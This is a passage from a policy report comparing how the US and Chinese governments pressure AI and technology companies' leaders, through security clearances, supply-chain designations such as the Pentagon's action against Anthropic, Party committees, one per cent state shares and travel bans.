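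SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it did not expect much effect on its business. Its shares still fell, and Krebs resigned a week later, saying the fight was his and not the company's. No result of either review seems to be public, and Krebs does not appear to have brought a lawsuit like Zaid's. A frontier developer with dozens of cleared engineers working beside the military would have much more to lose than SentinelOne, and its board would face more pressure to part with the executive.

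Trump also used clearances against law firms that had employed his opponents or taken cases he disliked. Between March and April 2025 he signed orders against Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders suspended the clearances of the firms' staff, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened the government contracts of their clients. Trump withdrew the order against Paul Weiss after the firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. Eight more firms made similar deals without having received an order, bringing the total promised to about $940 million.

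The other four firms sued, and each won in the district court between May and June 2025. In March 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reverse those rulings, and the court heard the law firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May 2026. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power in BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told the judges the president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because the person had refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision. A 1995 presidential order forbids agencies to discriminate by race or religion when they grant clearances, but under the government's argument, only the executive branch could enforce that rule.

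The Knight Institute's *Amicus Brief*, filed on Zaid's side, argues that courts can review retaliatory decisions even if they must leave ordinary ones alone. Courts seem not to have ruled in either case by early December 2026. So far, those who went to court have won. But the pressure had its greatest effect before any judge ruled, on firms that decided a lawsuit was too risky. A company with one dominant customer would find it even harder to sue.

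The revocations have continued. In August 2026 Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said he would sue to get his clearance back, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). AI companies often recruit former officials like Kendall as directors and advisers. If those people can lose a clearance by displeasing the White House, they have a reason to be cautious when they advise or oversee a company too.

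### Demands that companies remove an executive

The president has also asked companies directly to dismiss someone. On 7 August 2025 Trump wrote that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED" and must resign immediately. Senator Tom Cotton had just asked Intel's board about Tan's investments in Chinese technology companies, some with reported links to the Chinese military, and about Cadence, a design-software company that Tan led until 2021. In July Cadence had agreed to plead guilty to selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university.

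The questions about Tan's investments were reasonable, and investigators would ask them under the foreign influence guideline. But Tan got no hearing and no investigation with a published result. Trump met him four days after calling for his resignation and then praised him. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about ten per cent, mostly in exchange for grants it had already been promised. Tan kept his job, but outsiders cannot tell whether this was because he showed that his investments were harmless or because Trump got something he wanted more than a resignation.

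In a September 2025 post, Trump demanded that Microsoft dismiss Lisa Monaco, its president of global affairs, who had been deputy attorney general under Biden. He mentioned that she had already lost her clearances, but he pressured Microsoft by pointing to its major government contracts. Microsoft did not publicly respond and does not appear to have acted on the demand. A company of Microsoft's size could ignore the demand because the government would struggle to do without its software, but a younger company might not have that protection.

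### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The largest use of security powers against an AI company also involved no stated use of clearances. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions on Claude but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to agree.

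According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth made two threats at that meeting. One was to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security. The other was to treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

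Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that "I think we are very close here" on the latest draft contract.

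Two courts have reached different results because the cases involved different laws. In the California case, the Pentagon relied on a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon's case rested entirely on a four-page memorandum. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence otherwise. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, largely because it had criticised them in the press.

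Lin ruled in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She also ruled that it should have given the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before the designation took effect. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

The other designation relied on a 2018 supply-chain security law, and Anthropic challenged it in the appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in its maker could justify the designation, according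 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The same two judges upheld the designation on 25 September, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

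The table compares the ways in which the government has put pressure on people and companies, and the protection each one leaves them.

| Action | Protection beforehand | Who can hear a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a contractor's employee a clearance | Written reasons and a hearing, though officials can suspend access first | A Defense Department judge, then a board in the same department |
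| Revoking clearances by presidential memorandum | None in practice | Courts, if the appeals court in Washington agrees |
| Supply-chain designation under the older procurement law | Written findings, plus notice and a chance to reply, according to Judge Lin | A federal district court |
| Supply-chain designation under the 2018 law | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless the department claims urgency | The appeals court in Washington |
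| Publicly demanding a dismissal | None | Usually nobody |

### What the Anthropic case shows about vetting

Anthropic's terms already included the two bans on military use when it passed the government's vetting for a facility clearance, but passing did not protect the company once its customer wanted different terms.

The dispute also shows how easily a contract disagreement can become a question of trust. The under secretary's memorandum described Anthropic's "risk level" as rising during the negotiations, partly because the company had become hostile in the press. A clearance official could write something similar about a chief executive under the heading of personal conduct, which covers questionable judgement and unreliability. Judge Lin was able to compare the memorandum with a legal definition of supply-chain risk and found that it did not meet the definition. Under Egan, a court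 reviewing a clearance decision would have much less to compare it with.

But nobody is known to have acted against the clearances of Anthropic or its employees. The officials who investigate and judge individual cases may be better insulated from politics than a defense secretary's office. The government also had less need to use clearances as pressure because it had broader tools. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by at least half and its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Withdrawing Amodei's clearance, if he has one, would have threatened only the company's classified work. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models did not depend on clearances either.

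Sometimes nobody can find out whether officials used their power over classified work as a punishment, because the executives best placed to complain often cannot describe the pressure without revealing secrets. Joseph Nacchio, a former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed that the National Security Agency dropped Qwest from classified contracts after he refused in 2001 to hand over customers' phone records, which he thought would be illegal. The claim emerged from his prosecution for insider trading. The judge kept the classified evidence out of the trial, a jury convicted him in 2007, and his account remains unproven.

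### When discretion favours a leader

The same freedom lets a president clear someone whom investigators would refuse. NBC News reported in January 2019 that two career White House security specialists had rejected Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, for a Top Secret clearance because they were worried about foreign influence. Kushner's first questionnaire had listed no foreign contacts, and he later added more than a hundred. The specialists' supervisor overruled them and approved him.

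A month later the New York Times reported that Trump had ordered his chief of staff, John Kelly, to give Kushner the clearance in May 2018, and that Kelly had recorded the order in a memo. Trump had said he was not involved, and Kushner's lawyer said officials had handled the case normally. Tricia Newbold, who worked in the White House security office, told a congressional committee that her superiors had reversed 25 refusals in all.

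Even if these accounts are right, the president probably broke no law, because he has the final say over who sees the executive branch's secrets. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump used that authority again to order immediate interim clearances of up to six months for staff on a list from the White House counsel, before their background investigations were finished.

How much a clearance tells an AI company about an executive depends on how the decision was made. A founder close to the president could receive one despite investigators' objections, and the company's board, investors and foreign partners would see the same result as if the investigation had gone well. In Elon Musk's case, a court allowed the government to withhold parts of his records that might have shown how it had treated him. Company leaders also learn what is expected of them when officials can use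 clearances to punish opponents and reward friends, even if officials rarely do so.

### The government's case for discretion

In the appeal over Mark Zaid's security clearance, the administration argued that the Constitution lets the president decide who can be trusted with classified information and that courts have no standard for judging predictions about who can be trusted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*.

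Officials deciding on a clearance are predicting how one person will behave, often from weak or conflicting evidence. If they must prove that a chief executive is disloyal before they can refuse, they will have to clear people about whom they have serious doubts. A wrong clearance can also do more harm than a wrong refusal, because a refused executive can do other work, while a wrongly cleared one might expose an agent or a weapon. Giving reasons for a refusal can be dangerous too. If officials tell an executive that they know about a private dinner in Abu Dhabi, they may reveal that one of the guests reports to them.

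The argument also rests on democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president who trusts the wrong people, but not a judge or an AI company's chief executive. Hegseth made much the same point about Anthropic when he objected to a supplier having a say in military operations.

All of this supports discretion over individual forecasts. It gives much less support to a memorandum that revokes dozens of people's clearances at once, because nobody made a forecast about any of them. It is also hard to see how national security required suspending clearances across SentinelOne. The reasoning would be weaker still if the government vetted AI leaders who do no classified work. Officials would then be deciding who may run a private company rather than who may read the government's own documents, and American courts normally expect to review the first kind of decision.

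### Safeguards

Some of the protections that critics want already exist on paper in a 1995 presidential order. People who are refused a clearance or have one revoked should get a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the head of the agency appoints the panel and, by its own terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The March 2025 memorandum showed that a president could ignore the process.

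The easiest improvement would be to require written reasons for clearance decisions. Officials could still lie, but they would be committed to one account. The government's case against Anthropic failed in California partly because it had to produce its four-page memorandum. For a company leader, the reasons should name the guideline applied and the facts behind the decision, and any secret part should go to a security-cleared lawyer.

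An independent panel would help only if the agency had to follow its decisions. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel, set up in 1997, hears cases from government staff and contractors who have used up their internal appeals. It can only advise the head of the department, and it does not take cases from job applicants, so it could not help a chief executive whom a company had chosen but not yet appointed. An American panel for company leaders would need to cover new appointments, decide by a fixed date and publish at least the number of refusals it overturned.

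Fixed criteria are hard to get right. The thirteen guidelines for granting clearances are public, and none of them mentions criticising the government or refusing a contract. It would be better to state that neither can count against anyone. Fixed criteria can also be prejudiced. In the 1980s the Defense Department routinely subjected gay applicants to longer investigations. A group of gay technology workers in Silicon Valley sued, but an appeals court upheld the policy in 1990.

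The conflict of interest in the Anthropic case is a reason to change who does the vetting. DCSA is part of the Defense Department, which buys the AI, so the defense secretary oversees both the department's side of a contract dispute and the people who clear the supplier's leaders. Until 2019 the federal government's civilian personnel office ran most background investigations, and moving them back there would make investigators somewhat more independent of the defense secretary. That would not be enough on its own, because the Defense Department also decided whether to clear its contractors' staff before 2019.

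A separate commission whose members serve fixed terms could take over clearance decisions for the largest AI developers, but its independence would still depend on the president's restraint. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had designed to be independent, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued. A vetting body without authority over procurement also could not stop the Pentagon from ending a contract, and probably should not be able to.

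Congress could do more than any president to limit this pressure, because the Supreme Court said in Egan that courts defer to the executive branch on clearances unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Congress has used this power cautiously. A 2014 law forbids agencies to revoke a government whistleblower's clearance in retaliation and provides an appeal within the executive branch, but it bars court review.

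When officials suspend a chief executive's clearance, the executive should lose access to classified documents immediately, but the company should keep its facility clearance until a panel has ruled, with a cleared colleague handling its classified business in the meantime. Contractors can already do something similar while a newly appointed leader waits for a decision. This narrow change would remove much of the pressure that a suspension puts on companies, because they would not have to choose between their chief executive and their contracts before a panel had heard the case.

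## Party committees and special management shares in Chinese AI companies

American officials can influence a company's leaders by granting, delaying or withdrawing security clearances, but only if the company does classified work. Chinese officials have more direct methods, which don't depend on classified work. The Communist Party has an organisation inside most large companies, a state fund can buy a small stake and appoint a director, and officials can stop a founder from leaving the country.

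### Party organisations in private companies

The Party's constitution, in an English text published by China Daily (2023), requires a Party organisation in every enterprise with three or more full members. The Party has about 100 million members, so almost any AI company with a few hundred staff will have at least three members. Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the Party organisation's activities. The law covers every company established in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign firms.

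Neither text gives the Party organisation a vote on a private company's board. Under the constitution, the organisation carries out Party policy, oversees the company's compliance with the law and leads the trade union. In a state-owned company, by contrast, the Party committee discusses and decides major issues. The lawyers Lewis and Wang explain in their guide to the new Company Law that the Party must now play a leading role in state-funded companies, including foreign-invested ones in which the state has a controlling share. A one per cent state holding should not bring a private company under that rule.

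The trade union gives the Party organisation an indirect way to take part in major decisions. Article 17 of the Company Law requires a company to consult its union before it restructures, dissolves or decides other major operational matters. Because the Party organisation leads the union, it can expect to hear of such plans and comment on them, although the company doesn't have to follow the advice.

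Party members elect the committee, but a higher Party body must approve its secretary. Members must accept Party discipline, so an executive who belongs to the Party has obligations to an organisation that the company's board does not control. The Party constitution also requires Party organisations to find and recommend talented people and to recruit members from "the forefront of production and work", which at an AI company would include the best engineers.

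Much of a Party committee's work consists of study sessions, recruitment and passing on policy. The committee matters more when its secretary also has a senior job in the company. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the committee secretary Zhang Fuping was also editor-in-chief, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a study by Sayari, which sells corporate risk data. In April 2018, after regulators shut down one of ByteDance's apps over vulgar content, its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen Party building and hire thousands more content reviewers.

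In September 2020 Ye Qing, a vice-chair of the official federation for private business, proposed expanding the role of Party organisations to include hiring decisions and internal audits. The proposal was not a law, and it is unclear how many private companies have adopted it. A committee secretary may well be able to stop an appointment by speaking privately to the founder, but for most companies this is an inference from the Party's general power.

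### How a one per cent stake gives the state a director

A special management share is a small state holding, often about one per cent, that comes with a board seat or a veto. Xi Jinping encouraged the idea in 2013, and in May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, told online news services to adopt it. Sayari explains that the original plan would have let media companies raise private and foreign money and compete abroad while the state kept some influence over them.

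The state usually buys into a Chinese subsidiary rather than the parent company. China restricts foreign ownership of internet media, so a group with foreign investors often has a parent in the Cayman Islands and puts its Chinese licences in a local company. Employees or founders own the local company on paper but sign contracts that give the parent control. A state fund buys one per cent of the local company and appoints a director.

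Two directors on a three-person board can normally outvote the third. To block a decision, the third director or the state fund needs a special right in the company's charter or shareholder agreement, such as a rule that certain decisions require its consent.

Weibo, a social network similar to X, has disclosed more about its arrangement than most companies. In April 2020 a state-owned investor called WangTouTongDa paid 10.7 million yuan for one per cent of Weibo's main licensed company, Beijing Weimeng. The investor can appoint one of Beijing Weimeng's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. Weibo staff own the other 99 per cent and have signed contracts that let Weibo vote their shares and, if necessary, buy them. The state investor has not signed such a contract, so Weibo cannot force it out.

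### ByteDance's Beijing unit

On 30 April 2021, a state-owned company called WangTouZhongWen acquired one per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service. Yang and Goh (2021) reported for Reuters that the ByteDance unit held some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for Toutiao, a news app.

WangTouZhongWen has three owners: a fund controlled by the internet regulator, the state broadcaster China Media Group, and the investment arm of Beijing's city government, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). It paid two million yuan, or about $309,000, for its 1% stake in the ByteDance unit, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price valued the unit at about $31 million, when private investors valued ByteDance at well over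 $100 billion. Much of the unit's value goes to its parent through contracts, which partly explains the low price. Even so, the investor was evidently buying a board seat rather than a share of the profits.

The investor appointed one of the unit's three directors, Wu Shugang, whom the South China Morning Post described as a government official. Wu had worked for the internet regulator and monitored online comments, according to Sayari. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the unit's charter gave Wu a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits. It also gave him a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay.

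These powers go well beyond content, and the vote on executives resembles vetting. But the published description does not show that Wu's vote could block an appointment the other two directors wanted, and there seems to be no public record of him stopping a decision.

ByteDance said the unit related only to some of its Chinese video and information services. A person familiar with the matter told Yang and Goh that the state has no stake in TikTok or the Cayman parent. Fortune (2023) described a company chart showing contracts that connect the unit to the parent. Sayari suggests that ByteDance may have renamed the unit to hide its link to the state, but the chart in Fortune listed the state's one per cent stake under the new name.

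The state's stake is only in ByteDance's Beijing unit, but that limit may matter less than ByteDance implied. An American AI company could put its classified work in a subsidiary and run its main business without that subsidiary. ByteDance cannot easily separate its business from the Beijing unit, because Douyin needs the licences the unit holds. If a state director could stop the unit from acting, the whole group's Chinese business would suffer.

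### Alibaba, Tencent and other holdings

The table lists the main reported stakes of about one per cent, using Reuters' reporting and Sayari's research.

| Group | Unit | State-linked holder | Date | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | WangTouTongDa | April 2020 | Holder can appoint one of three |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now renamed | WangTouZhongWen | April 2021 | Wu Shugang |
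| Kuaishou, a video app | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | Late 2022 | Shi Yesen |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Antler Information Technology | Online Investment Suicheng | January 2023 | Zhou Mo |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | Online Investment Zhicheng | October 2023 | No name reported |

The regulator's fund backs every holder in the table except Kuaishou's. At Alibaba, the regulator used its stake to tighten control over content on the video site Youku and the web browser UCWeb, according to press reports that Sayari cites.

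Much of this evidence comes from matching names in company records. Zhou Mo has the same name as a mid-level official at the internet regulator, and Shi Yesen has the same name as a former executive at a subsidiary of the broadcaster. Both matches are probably right. Chinese records also don't label special management shares, so researchers look for a one per cent stake, a state owner and a new director with no earlier connection to the company. A state-appointed director may not have special blocking rights. Kuaishou, for example, said in 2022 that the broadcaster had no veto over its business.

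ByteDance develops Doubao and Alibaba develops Qwen, two of China's best-known AI models. But the state's stakes are in units of these companies that the sources connect with video, news and web browsing, and there is no public evidence that those units own the model weights or supervise the researchers.

### DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot

There is evidence that the state has put money into companies that mainly build AI models, but apparently none that it holds special management shares in them. No public source seems to identify such a share, or a state-appointed director with a veto, at DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot. All three probably have Party organisations, because they are likely to employ at least three Party members, but what those organisations do is not public.

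Jiang (2026) reported in June, in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, chose to lead the company's first outside funding round himself and would keep control. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes a round of nearly $16 billion that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The terms are not public, but a state fund in a round of that size may have negotiated rights to information or consultation, as investors in American developers have done.

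Zhipu raised money from funds linked to several Chinese cities before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong's stock exchange generally requires investors' special rights to end when a company lists, so a veto over the listed parent is unlikely, though a special share in a subsidiary would still be possible. The internet regulator's fund also invested in two older AI companies, SenseTime and CloudWalk, but Yang and Goh do not report any board rights in either company.

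*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how common state money has become across Chinese technology. This makes it harder to tell an ordinary investment from one meant to give the state control. A city may invest in a model developer for the jobs and tax revenue and have no interest in choosing its executives.

The internet regulator can also investigate AI companies without a director on their boards. In September 2026 it was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot over their suspected handling of user queries involving Anthropic's model Claude, according to a Gizmodo report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Regulators also review chatbots before companies offer them to the Chinese public. The state may therefore need a board seat at these companies less than it did at the video platforms.

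### Content regulation or control?

One view is that special management shares are mainly a way to regulate content. The regulator's 2017 rule was about online news, most of the units run media services, and the veto at Weibo expressly covers content decisions. A director who can object before an app launches a feature may save the company from a later shutdown like the one ByteDance suffered in 2018. Sayari thinks Xi originally aimed, probably, to build a cooperative relationship between the Party and the industry rather than to limit private companies.

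The other view is that content was a convenient starting point for wider control over the companies. Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong lawyer whom Yang and Goh interviewed, saw the ByteDance stake as an attempt to rein in companies that had gained too much data and power. He expected many of them to become something close to state enterprises. According to press reports that Sayari cites, Beijing also wanted to secure control of TikTok's algorithm after President Trump tried to force a sale of the American business in 2020. Wu's reported say over mergers and executives' pay supports this view, since neither is a content decision.

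The two views are harder to tell apart because outsiders cannot see how the directors voted. Most likely, the regulator created the shares to control media and then obtained broader powers because it could. Controlling content would also be a reason for the state to extend the system to AI companies, since a chatbot produces text for millions of people. Sayari warns that the government could use these shares in other industries, but no case is known at a model developer, which suggests that the government has not made this a priority.

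### What research has found

No well-known study isolates the effect of one per cent shares on companies. Only a few companies have them, all are large, and the state chose these companies for reasons that also affect their profits. A fall in ByteDance's growth after 2021 could be due to the state-appointed director, that year's regulatory campaign or the size the company had already reached.

Research on Party organisations has looked mainly at company charters. Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied the charters of Chinese listed companies after the Party told state-owned firms in 2015 to write its role into them. Most state-owned firms complied, though their provisions varied. A small minority of private companies also added Party provisions, though they were not required to, and politically connected companies were more likely to do so. This suggests that some private companies use the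 Party's presence to signal loyalty. Because charters record formal powers, the study could not observe what committees did in meetings.

The evidence about state investment more broadly is better. Using registration records of the owners of all Chinese firms, Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Zheng Song and Xin Wang found that private owners with direct or indirect equity ties to the state increased their share of registered capital by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. They estimated that the spread of these ties may have raised private output by about four per cent a year, partly because connected owners invested in smaller owners. Their study included ordinary joint ventures, and they relied on an economic model to separate the effect of the ties from the state's tendency to choose strong partners.

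Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu avoided that selection problem with an experiment in China's venture capital and private equity market. They showed fund managers profiles of possible investors and randomly varied whether the investor had government ties. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their answers to match them with real investors. On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, and this dislike was strongest among the most successful managers. Their answers to follow-up questions suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions. Even if a state stake brings business to a company, it may therefore deter the founders who least need the money.

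### Travel limits on AI staff and founders

Since 2025, Chinese officials have also tried to restrict AI leaders' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. In 2018, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei, at America's request. In March 2025, press reports said that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

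By May 2026, the advice had apparently become a restriction. Bloomberg reported that Beijing had prevented senior AI engineers at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek from travelling abroad, amid fears that Western companies would poach them.

China's new border rules took effect on 15 September 2026. Officials can now stop people from leaving if they suspect them of endangering China's industries by illegally exporting or trading technology, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes an exit ban for people whose illegal activities threaten national or industrial security. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), places the rules in the context of the technology race with the United States.

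Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources described restrictions that went further than those published rules because they applied even without any suspicion. According to InternetUA's summary, the restrictions covered well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important AI companies. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips abroad. Officials had already told several specialists about the family rule and planned to extend the list. Anonymous sources are weaker evidence than a published regulation, but these accounts agree with the earlier reports about Alibaba and DeepSeek.

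Cleared American executives mostly only have to report their foreign trips. Chinese founders on the list have to ask permission to travel, and they did not agree to this by seeking a government contract. The restriction probably reduces their exposure to foreign intelligence services abroad, but it does little to prevent approaches online or in China. It could also drive away the people it is meant to keep. Bloomberg concluded that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

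Restricting an executive's family also gives the state leverage over the executive. American investigators look for such leverage when a security clearance applicant has close relatives living under a foreign government. A Chinese-born founder in California with nothing to hide could still face a harder investigation because Beijing had stopped a parent or sibling from travelling.

### The Manus case

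Manus shows that a Chinese AI company can move abroad and still be subject to Chinese government control. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and launched the Manus AI agent in March 2025. After a $75 million funding round led by the American firm Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, which helped it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

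Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a review, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that they had told two of Manus's founders not to leave China during the review. In the spring, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta on national security grounds to undo the purchase.

Meta complied, although it is an American company and Manus was based in Singapore. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operations (CNA, 2026, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*). Manus said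 it would delete some users' data from the period since the purchase and gave them until 23 August to make copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The announcement left it publicly unclear who would own the company and on what terms.

No special management share or Party committee is known to have played a role in the case. The planning agency relied on its power over foreign investment, much as CFIUS can make a foreign buyer sell an American company. If the report about the founders is right, officials also had leverage over two people in China whose freedom to travel depended on the outcome. A director with a veto could have stopped the sale earlier and more quietly, but only while the company still needed its Chinese unit.

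### The American government's holdings in U.S. Steel and Intel

The United States has begun to take similar positions in companies. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share" as a condition of approving the deal. The share pays no dividend but lets the president appoint one independent director. The company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, transfer jobs or production abroad, cut its promised investment or close certain plants. These rights belong to Donald Trump while he is president and pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

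The administration used this power within three months. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, in November 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company reversed its decision. This U.S. case is the best-documented example of a golden share overruling management.

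The terms also require U.S. Steel's chief executive and most of its directors to be American citizens. A citizenship rule is a crude form of vetting because it excludes foreigners without any check on the Americans who qualify.

The US government's stake of about ten per cent in Intel is almost the opposite of a Chinese special management share. The government paid $8.9 billion, received no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The Chinese state investor paid about $310,000 for its stake in a ByteDance unit and got to appoint a director. But a passive stake does not prevent informal pressure, and Trump had publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks before the deal.

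The American and Chinese cases still differ in some ways. U.S. Steel published the terms of its golden share, while outsiders know the terms of ByteDance's through a newspaper's account of the charter. American companies can go to court, as Anthropic did, and newspapers and opposition politicians can attack a president who misuses a golden share. A Chinese company that sued the internet regulator over its own director would be taking a much greater risk.

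### Taking a seat or judging who may sit

Vetting assesses a person before she is appointed, while a state director can oversee her decisions afterward. In the invented example of Corvane, an official would vet the chief scientist's fitness to become chief executive and then have little further involvement with her. A state director would not investigate her unless the charter gave the director a vote on her appointment, but would still be on the board if she wanted to skip a security review two years later.

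If the US government took a one per cent share in Corvane, with a director who could veto any transfer of model weights abroad, this would cover something the NISPOM leaves out. The director would read the security audits and could object before the company copied anything to an untested data centre. This arrangement would work even if Corvane had no government contracts, and it would not require an intrusive investigation of anyone's family.

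The same director would see Corvane's negotiating position with the Pentagon. With such a director at Anthropic in February 2026, the government could have learned how far the company would go to protect its bans on certain military uses of Claude. A director who owed loyalty to the president might also find reasons to delay a safety measure the president disliked. The outside directors whom the Pentagon approves for foreign-owned contractors would suit Corvane better, because the government checks their independence and cannot simply tell them how to vote.

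A state share would also leave most of the company's leadership unexamined. Corvane's other directors could have hidden debts to a foreign intelligence service, and the government's director would know only what they chose to disclose. The government would still have to investigate them to find such debts.
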